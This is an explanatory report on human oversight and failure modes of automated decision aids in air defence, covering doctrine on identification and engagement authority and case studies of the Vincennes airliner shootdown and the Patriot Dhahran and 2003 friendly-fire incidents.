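# Human oversight and failure modes of machine-learning decision aids in coordinated air defence

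## How a coordinated air defence decides what to shoot

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and stopping them before they strike. In a coordinated air defence, many radars, ships, missile batteries and fighter aircraft exchange sensor data over radio networks, and commanders divide the targets among them. The military usually calls this an "integrated air defence system". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which sets out doctrine for the US armed forces, defines it as an aggregate of sensors, weapons, communications and people from several services, under one area air defence commander. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records that a new edition of the Joint Chiefs' publication came out in April 2023, so some procedures may have changed.

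Computers have helped air defences decide what to shoot for more than half a century. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how gun crews used to put up a "curtain of steel" against whatever threatened them, with little coordination between neighbouring crews. Guided missiles cost too much to use that way, so the task became to pick the best-placed unit and have it fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. The US Army's Missile Minder command system recommended which unit should take which threat, and operators could let it generate the commands as well. Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, built this kind of logic into the weapon itself.

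Engineers wrote that software as fixed rules. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, came much later. Most of the accidents that people now cite as warnings about machine learning involved fixed rules or no automation at all.

### From echo to shared track

An unidentified aircraft is flying towards a defended coast, and a ship's radar receives an echo from it. One echo is only a detection. When several echoes in a row fit the motion of one object, software opens a *track*, a running estimate of that object's position, speed and identity, and updates it with each new report. An operator can also open a track by hand. All the tracks that a unit or network holds at one moment make up its *air picture*.

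A battery on shore may be following the same aircraft. The ship and the battery share their tracks over a *data link*, a radio network such as Link 16 that carries tracks, identities and orders between platforms. Software then decides whether the two tracks belong to one aircraft or two, which is called *correlation*. Correlation depends on *registration*, the alignment of the sensors' positions, headings and clocks. If one radar's heading is off by one degree, an aircraft 100 km away appears about 1.7 km from its true position, and the network may show two aircraft where there is one. Operators can merge or separate tracks if they notice that the software got them wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want crews to resolve every such ambiguity before anyone fires, if time allows.

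### Putting a name to the track

Identification can be positive or procedural. Positive identification relies on evidence from the object itself, such as a visual sighting or a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report of its position. The most common tool is *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio signal that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, since its transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridors, heights and times counts as friendly, while one that departs from them may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Crews can also give one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it, a practice known in the doctrine as "guilt by association".

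An identification matrix, which is a logic tree, combines these clues and sorts each track into classes such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. On Patriot batteries and on ships with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence combat system, software can assign the label without human involvement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that this saves time when the sky is crowded, but say it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and protection for an enemy mislabelled as friendly.

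Suppose the aircraft off the coast gives no IFF reply and is a few kilometres outside its corridor. The tree may return "unknown" or, under stricter criteria, "assumed hostile". A person with identification authority can accept that classification, call the aircraft by radio or send a fighter to look at it. Either check takes minutes.

### Ranking, assignment and the shot

Software next projects where the track is heading and when it could reach something on the commander's list of defended assets, and ranks the track against all the others. The next step is *weapon-target assignment*, which means choosing which *interceptor* (a missile, drone or aircraft sent to destroy the object) goes to which threat. The choice is obvious with one intruder and one battery in range, but becomes a hard optimisation problem with dozens of each. The system usually shows the result to a crew member as a recommendation.

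The *engagement* commits a weapon to one track. After launch, computers steer the interceptor with fresh radar data, and the operator may still be able to abort it in flight. A person or program must then judge whether the target is still flying and whether to shoot again. A mistake in this judgement wastes an interceptor or lets the target through.

The time available for all this varies greatly with the target. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, collects public figures on the speeds of missiles and drones. It leaves out crewed aircraft, so this report uses an ordinary airliner's cruising speed for them. Dividing 100 km by each speed gives the time each object needs to cover its last 100 km.

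| Object | Speed, km per minute | Last 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven drone | 2.9 | about 34 minutes |
| Airliner | about 15 | about 7 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 16 | about 6 minutes |
| Supersonic cruise missile | 62 | about 1.6 minutes |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 62 | about 1.6 minutes |

The real margin is smaller because the interceptor's own flight takes up part of the time, and radar detects an object near the ground late, when it comes over the horizon. In the scenarios that Jones and colleagues simulated, the time left after detection ranged from 58.7 minutes for a drone to 1.5 minutes for a hypersonic missile. They assigned the decisions to people in the slowest case, to people assisted by an AI aid in the intermediate cases, and to full automation in the fastest. They calculated these times from published ranges and speeds and did not measure crews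 at work. The inputs are also rough. For example, they list a range of 12,000 km for one Chinese anti-ship missile, many times the usual estimates.

### Who may order the shot

The crew at the console often has no authority to fire. American doctrine separates three permissions. Identification authority is the right to label a track. Commit authority is the right to make a unit prepare, for instance by sending a fighter towards the intruder. Engagement authority is the right to decide on the shot. It starts with the commander of the whole joint force, who normally passes it to the area air defence commander. That officer can pass it on to regional and sector commanders, who can pass it to a battalion or a single battery. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) builds on the same principle of central control and decentralised execution. It also cautions that, although displays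 now let senior officers run single missions from far away, doing so seldom suits a fast air battle.

How far down the chain of command the authority to fire goes depends on the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a sector commander or someone higher decides on enemy aircraft, a missile battery may decide on ballistic missiles, and the lowest short-range unit may decide on cruise missiles and drones. This is partly because fast targets leave less time to refer the decision upward. It is also because friendly aircraft are common over a defended area, while a ballistic missile coming down on it is very unlikely to be friendly. Neither reason applies well to drones, which are often slow, and small hostile drones look much like small friendly ones.

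A battery operates under one of three modes of control. Under centralised control, it must ask its headquarters for permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, it can engage without asking, and the headquarters steps in only to stop a mistaken shot or to keep two batteries from firing at the same target. In "autonomous" operation, the battery has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander decides alone under the last rules received; the term does not mean that a machine acts without a crew.

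The weapons control status sets the general threshold for firing. At "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly; at "tight", only at what they have identified as hostile; at "hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Every set of rules allows self-defence, although the U.S. Air Force notes that this may not cover the defence of others. A crew that believes a missile is homing on its own radar can therefore fire without asking permission. This means the label on a track can change whose permission the crew needs, and a wrong label can remove the one check that would have caught the error.

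New networks are changing these arrangements. The U.S. Army (2020) describes its existing defences as coordinated but not integrated, with one system, such as Patriot, engaging a target while the others monitor in case they are needed. IBCS, a command network that links the Army's sensors and launchers, lets brigades and higher headquarters control radars directly. They may also receive engagement authority.

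### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon system has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve each engagement before it fires, and a *human on the loop* if it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for some 35 years, explains that the system works the first way in semi-automatic mode and the second way in automatic mode.

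Hawley and colleagues adapt a ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from fully manual to fully automatic control. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which is called having a human in the loop. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the action, which is called having a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the operator. It reports the action afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if programmed to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

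A battery may run tracking at a high level of automation, identification at a middle one and firing at level 5, so no single number describes the whole system. The level also changes with the target. According to the Army manual quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where software detects and tracks the target but a person decides whether to fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home on radars, and they typically choose automatic. The classification of a track therefore affects how much human checking it gets. If the software misclassifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the crew would typically handle it in automatic mode, which involves the least human checking.

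These decision aids turn the operator's job into *supervisory control*, which means monitoring and correcting an automated process instead of doing the task by hand. They also encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Hawley doubts that the official requirement of "positive human control" does much to ensure human oversight, since in his experience "a warm body" at the console has been enough to satisfy it. He also objects that Patriot's automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the engagement logic short of stopping it.

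### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed rule is a condition that an engineer wrote down, for example that an aircraft outside the corridor with no IFF reply is assumed hostile. After an accident, investigators can usually find out which condition applied. Fixed rules are weakest in cases that nobody foresaw. Hawley calls such software brittle because it sorts ambiguous situations into definite categories and leaves the rest to an operator who may lack the time or expertise.

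A learned model is fitted to examples instead of being given such a list of conditions. Developers give it many recorded or simulated tracks with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit. In use it returns a score, perhaps 0.93 for "cruise missile". It can use combinations of clues that no engineer would have thought to write down, but it is hard to say afterwards why a given track scored 0.93 and not 0.4. Its accuracy also depends on its examples, and *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the situations met in use, can ruin that accuracy without any visible fault. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whom Brookings quotes, considers this normal because a battlefield always varies more than the training data. The scores also need *calibration*, meaning that about 93 in 100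 of all the tracks that score 0.93 should turn out to be cruise missiles.

Brookings uses Patriot's misidentifications in 2003 to illustrate the training-data problem, but this is only an analogy, because Patriot's classification followed programmed criteria. The similarity is that operators of both programmed and machine-learning software have little time to check a label that appears certain.

Developers are introducing learned models mainly to identify objects, rank threats and recommend an interceptor. Jones and colleagues looked more widely, examining each of the 17 functions they counted in the chain that require a decision as a candidate for AI or more automation. Their paper is a design study and does not show that any force has fielded such a system.

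### Fratricide and leakers

The last step in the chain is deciding whether to fire on a track that may still be uncertain. Firing on one's own or an allied aircraft is *fratricide*. Shooting down an airliner is not strictly fratricide, but it is the same kind of error. If the crew holds fire on a hostile object, it may become a *leaker*, an attacker that gets through. Leakers also occur when the radar misses an object or no interceptor is free, and a crew more willing to fire would not prevent those.

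Requiring stronger evidence before firing protects friends but lets more attackers through. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *F* the harm of shooting a friend and *L* the harm of letting an attacker through. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from firing and *p* × *L* from holding fire. Leaving aside misses and the cost of interceptors, firing is the lesser harm when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*). If both harms weigh the same, the threshold is 0.5. If killing a friend is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the defence no longer fires at hostile tracks with *p* between 0.5 and 0.9, so they get through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same reasoning to a mass attack, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, in which a commander may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to keep an attacker from reaching its target.

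The value of *p* depends on what is flying as well as on the quality of the sensor. According to Defense Science Board figures reported by Brookings, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Software that caught all nine attacks and mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have raised 41 false alarms, so about four in five of its alarms would have pointed at an aircraft. Even with one mistake in ten thousand sorties, about a third of the alarms would have been false.

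Commanders can change the threshold by order. After two Patriot fratricides in that war, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval, so the order took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

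Only better information or more chances to shoot can lower both errors at once. A second layer of interceptors helps because the outer layer can let a doubtful track pass without giving up the defended asset. Waiting also helps, because a closer look often resolves the doubt. Larry Lewis, an analyst cited by Brookings, recommends this "tactical patience" for uncrewed systems, whose loss a commander can accept. Waiting suits a slow drone half an hour away much better than a ballistic missile 90 seconds from impact.

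## 1988: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy expected its Aegis combat system to give crews more time and better information. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in August 1988 that its long-range radar found aircraft early, its computers tracked many of them at once, and its displays combined the sensor data, so officers could gather facts and make considered judgements. Crowe added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, which people still had to do.

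Crowe wrote this six weeks after the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. He was endorsing the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), which concluded from the ship's data tapes that the radar and computers had worked as designed. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route, but the crew believed that a fighter was diving at them.

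The accident involved no learned model, so it is evidence about crews, displays and procedures, not about the accuracy of machine learning. Fixed rules for automatic identification were not used either. The one that Fogarty describes applied to tracks flying at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed. A crew member gave the airliner its first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", because a standing order required that label for every track that originated in Iran.

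### The seven minutes of the flight

Iran and Iraq had been at war for almost eight years, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. At 06:43 UTC on 3 July 1988, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. The nearby airport at Bandar Abbas served both military and civil aircraft. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there in late June, and on three of the previous four days an F-14 patrol had begun at about 07:00. Intelligence reports had also warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The crew of the Vincennes had some reason to expect a fighter, but ten civil flights were also scheduled from the airport that day. One of them, Iran Air Flight 655 to Dubai, took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late.

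The table sets the ship's tapes against what the crew reported at the time or recalled in testimony. Distances are from the Vincennes.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km away, 900 ft | Labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 63 km, 6,160 ft | "Possible F-14" with a military transponder code, announced over the internal voice circuit |
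| 06:51 | 54 km, 7,000 ft | Reported to the task force commander as an inbound Iranian F-14 |
| 06:52 | 46 km, 8,400 ft | One operator later recalled 12,000 ft at this distance, followed by a descent |
| 06:53 | 28 km, 11,000 ft | Another later recalled 7,700 ft |
| 06:54 | 22 km, 12,370 ft, 380 knots | The identification supervisor later recalled 7,800 ft, 445 knots and descending |

At 06:51 the Vincennes told the task force commander that it would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles (37 km) away unless the aircraft turned. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. When the aircraft reached 37 km, Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it.

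Rogers was also fighting the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew ran the battle. At 06:54:05 Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and struck the airliner at 13,500 feet, still inside its air corridor. Fogarty estimates that Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

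The false reports of a descent came mostly in the last half minute before that decision. They went over an internal circuit that is not on Fogarty's list of taped channels, so the exact words are known only from testimony. The ship's report that afternoon still described an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet, and Crowe at first told the press that it had been diving and outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts.

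### Two track numbers for one airliner

Ships on a data link refer to an aircraft by its track number. Flight 655 had two, and Fogarty's timeline shows how it acquired them:

1. At 06:47 the Vincennes reported the airliner over the network as track 4474.
2. At 06:48 the frigate USS Sides, about 33 km to the north-east, reported the same aircraft as track 4131.
3. Software on the Vincennes correctly matched the two tracks, kept the number 4131 and sent a message to drop 4474.
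4. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, transmitted the number 4474 for a different aircraft, a friendly strike jet over the Gulf of Oman.
5. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. It was some 200 km away and flying at 448 knots.

The software correctly matched the reports that belonged together, unlike some later networks, which made correlation errors. The danger came from reusing the airliner's old track number within three minutes, while people who had first known the airliner by that number were still at their consoles.

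The official inquiry did not connect this to the shootdown. Fogarty found no moment when two aircraft held the same number, and concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred. Later accounts made the connection. Cox (2018), in *H-020-1*, a history by the director of the Navy's history office, writes that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but it described the American jet. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, had already found support for Rogers's own argument that the crew had mixed up two aircraft. She used regression and correlation to compare the recorded speeds and altitudes with those the witnesses remembered.

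The official finding and the later accounts can both be right, because an old track number can mislead someone who asks about it even if no two aircraft ever share it. The speeds that several operators remembered, 445 to 450 knots, also fit the jet much better than the airliner. But Fogarty's timeline does not include the question and answer that Cox reports, and Dotterway relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the outcome. A statistical match between remembered and recorded figures cannot show that the exchange took place.

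The remembered altitude may also have come from the airliner's fall towards the sea. It passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit it, and Fogarty concluded that at least one operator had remembered this figure and placed it too early.

The crew had called the aircraft an F-14 at 06:50, a minute before 4474 passed to the jet. The mix-up over the reused number therefore could have strengthened Rogers's belief that the aircraft was a threat, but did not cause it.

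Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports influenced his decision to fire. Crowe thought they probably did not determine it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers had only seconds left. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty lists 16 grounds for the decision, and the reported speed and descent are only part of one. He also says that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

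The timing of Rogers's decision gives Crist's view some support, but the shrinking distance alone could have led Rogers to fire. He already believed that the aircraft was an F-14 when he let it cross the 37 km line, and he fired only after hearing that it was descending. By then the distance had also halved. The aircraft was inside the range of the air-to-surface missiles that Rogers feared, and his own missiles became less effective within about 18 km.

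### The transponder code and the missing trend

The F-14 label came from a misread transponder signal. Aircraft answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge in one of several modes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not rule out a fighter. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for it. Intelligence had linked one Mode II code, 1100, to Iranian F-14s.

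Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles struck. The identification supervisor was reading a separate device, the remote control indicator, which picked up replies from a selected distance. When he selected the airliner on the runway, he set that distance to Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the aircraft, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty believes that the device then displayed a Mode II reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far, which would have let the reply reach the ship. This effect is called ducting.

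Nobody has proved where the signal came from. Cox thinks an F-14 was the most likely source, while Fogarty allows for a transport or another type of fighter. The main Aegis computer, which links every reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. Another operator challenged the aircraft again after the announcement and received only Mode III. The label stayed in place, although this result should have cast doubt on it.

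Crowe argued that the error made no practical difference. He reasoned that the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" without the F-14 report, and that an attacker could send Mode III or nothing at all. The rules may have treated the aircraft the same way in either case, but the report was followed by a marked increase in the crew's certainty about what it was. Their first warning on the military distress frequency addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft". Two minutes later they called it an "Iranian fighter", and a minute after that an "Iranian F-14".

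The warnings were a poor test of the label, because an airliner might not hear them or know they were meant for it. Those on the civil distress frequency gave a course, speed and altitude, but only the last, from the Sides, included a flight number or transponder code. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. Each American ship had only one radio for civil frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour, so the Vincennes could not simply call the controllers. A crew member checked the airline timetable but, according to Cox, missed the flight because the room was dark, the flight was late and the time zones were confusing.

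Altitude was the clue that could have corrected all this, and Fogarty calls it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The four large screens in front of the senior officers showed a track's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its current altitude. To find that, an operator had to select the track and read a figure on a small console display. The display showed no trend, so during a gun battle the operator had to remember the previous figure and compare the two to know whether the aircraft was climbing.

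Fogarty suggests how this could have led the crew to believe, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending. The tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates as the aircraft approached, may have given only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two figures on his display. The distance to an approaching aircraft falls steadily, so anyone who mistook it for altitude would have thought the aircraft was diving.

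### Stress, displays or command

Fogarty put more weight on stress. From the Navy psychiatrist and physiologist who advised him, he took the idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit a story they already believe. On this account, the Mode II report convinced the coordinator that he was watching an F-14, which he would expect to descend on an attack run. He thought the officer in charge of air defence was weak and began to act as a leader himself, and by the end he was shouting. Crowe notes that three others shared his belief in the descent but may not have reached it independently.

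The idea of "scenario fulfillment" fits the testimony, but the evidence for it is thin. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody had measured the crew's stress. The idea can also explain almost any error that matches what the person expected. The swapped figures and the reused track number are more specific explanations for the false descent, though neither rules out stress.

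Some criticism of the equipment came from inside the chain of command. Crowe visited an Aegis mock-up with the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, and concluded that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. The tapes also show the crew struggling with the controls. As the aircraft closed in, the air defence officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button when prompted to select a weapon. Another operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times because the air defence officer had not completed the authorisation. Either poor training or poor design would explain these problems. Even so, the press presented the findings as a choice between people and equipment, as in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

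Dotterway rejected stress as the main cause. She argued that the organisation lacked feedback that would have exposed the confusion between two aircraft. Rogers's staffing changes support part of her argument, whether or not the track numbers were confused. He had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in charge of the ship's air defence. The trusted officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on the information reaching Rogers. The correct altitude was on a console directly in front of the trusted officer, but he did not look at it. He relied on people he knew to be reliable, and testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

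This is close to the opposite of automation bias, since the crew took a colleague's word over a correct display. A different kind of deference to the machine did occur on the Sides. The ship's captain, David Carlson, had directed a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft and seen no reaction. The aircraft was climbing and gave off none of the signals he expected from a fighter. Cox writes that Carlson judged it an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had better information. Fogarty records only that Carlson judged it no threat, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Members of his crew had identified the aircraft as a regular civil flight and testified that they told the officer directing the Sides's weapons, who did not remember being told.

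Other critics blamed Rogers for being in the gun battle at all. He had taken his ship 50 miles from its assigned station, was ordered back, and then turned towards the gunboats again when his helicopter reported fire from one of them. The pursuit took the Vincennes into Iranian waters. Cox reports that some officers thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency, and that film shot on board shows cheering and confusion. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and no one faced discipline. That finding covers the last few minutes and does not address the complaint that a more cautious captain would have had more attention to spare for the aircraft.

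### TADMUS and the search for better displays

The official recommendations covered people and equipment. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way for the transponder reader to follow a selected track. Crowe wanted the equipment to indicate whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also called for research on stress, and for exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners. Crist proposed measuring how overload affects people in battle simulations. Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

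In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It developed team training and a prototype decision aid for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The prototype plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so officers could see a climb without remembering earlier figures. A second display showed the evidence for and against possible explanations for an aircraft's behaviour, and was meant to counter the habit of noticing only what fits the first explanation. Other windows ranked the tracks and listed the warnings and defensive steps due at each distance.

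The programme's researchers, among them Susan Hutchins, Richard Kelly and Jeffrey Morrison, tested the prototype on eight experienced Navy command teams. The teams worked through simulated peacekeeping missions in crowded coastal waters, with and without the prototype added to their usual displays. The results, published in 1996, showed that teams using the prototype identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, took more of the defensive actions that the scenarios called for against imminent threats, and spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation.

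These results support the view that the Vincennes crew's displays had made a hard task harder. But eight teams are a small sample, and because they received all the new displays together, the comparison cannot show whether the altitude plot, the list of evidence or something else helped. Simulated missions also lack the fear of a real attack. Most importantly, taking more defensive action against real threats does not show that a team would hold fire on an airliner. Misidentification also continued after the displays of the 1980s. In 2024, another Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea.

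## 1991 to 2005: the Patriot missile system and its errors

The computers on the Vincennes tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misread the data. The Patriot accidents of 1991 and 2003 began with wrong information from the system itself, which its crews had little means of correcting. Patriot used rules and arithmetic that engineers had written, not machine learning, so the accidents are evidence about how people supervise an automated weapon but not about how accurately a learned model would classify aircraft.

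### Dhahran and the drifting clock

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that 97 people were wounded and that no Patriot was launched. The Scud got through because the Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never tracked it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

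Patriot's radar first searches with a wide beam. When it detects an object that moves like a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be at the next look and processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms the track, and the system loses the object if it is outside the gate. The prediction uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate away from the target.

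The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software converted this count before using it in the prediction. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer, a 1970s design, held numbers in only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits and lost a little time with every tick. By GAO's figures, the error reached 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, which is about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

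| Hours of continuous running | Clock error, seconds | Shift of the range gate, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift equals the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, and GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours roughly 575 metres. The battery would have lost the Scud at either speed. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli batteries had recorded a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than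 100 hours.

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) traces the Patriot's timing error to an incomplete software correction. The program needed a more accurate time calculation in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. When the software calculated the interval between two radar pulses, it therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the slow clock's accumulated error stayed in the result. The partial correction was worse than a consistent error, because two times with nearly the same error would have lost most of it in the subtraction.

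The crew could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told them how often to do so. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, since the designers had expected Patriot to move every few hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army knew of the fault only because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had refused to attach recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down.

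Requiring a person to approve each shot does not protect against this kind of failure, because the system had no tracked target to present for approval. A warning sent two weeks earlier, with a specific limit on running time, could have helped. Even that might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

### The Tornado

After the Gulf War, the Army had great confidence in Patriot. Hawley traces part of the later trouble to the system's automatic mode, whose engagement logic came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed for a nuclear attack, and its designers accepted a very high risk of error. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in 1991, but the Army then reduced its crews' training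 and experience.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the fullest public account, summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The aircraft had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough for a descending bomber to meet them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraqi weapons.

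The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no answer. It could send one in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but its crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during its mission. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown it. Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the transponder could still answer in that mode, and a complete loss of power would have prevented that.

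The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They were operating autonomously, in the sense described earlier, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider air picture. The board thought that picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

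The Ministry of Defence puts the time the crew had at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. Neither source specifies when the count starts, so the figures may measure different intervals. The accounts also leave some doubt about the crew's part in the launch. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, but Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries were then in automatic mode, in which case the crew could only have vetoed the shot.

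US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Defense Department news report, says the command blamed the misidentification on the transponder failure and found no negligence by the crew, who had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but listed the rules among the causes, since they did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that had been mislabelled. The board's finding is more useful for prevention because transponders fail, and a pilot could follow the coalition's procedure for aircraft without IFF only if he knew that his own had stopped working.

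### The F-16 and the F/A-18

About two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him. He took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, according to a 2004 article from The Register reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that it mistakenly identified the F-16 as hostile. The system fires unless a person intervenes, and nobody was at the screens to do so, but the pilot fired first. Neither account gives an IFF result or the length of time the radar had followed the aircraft.

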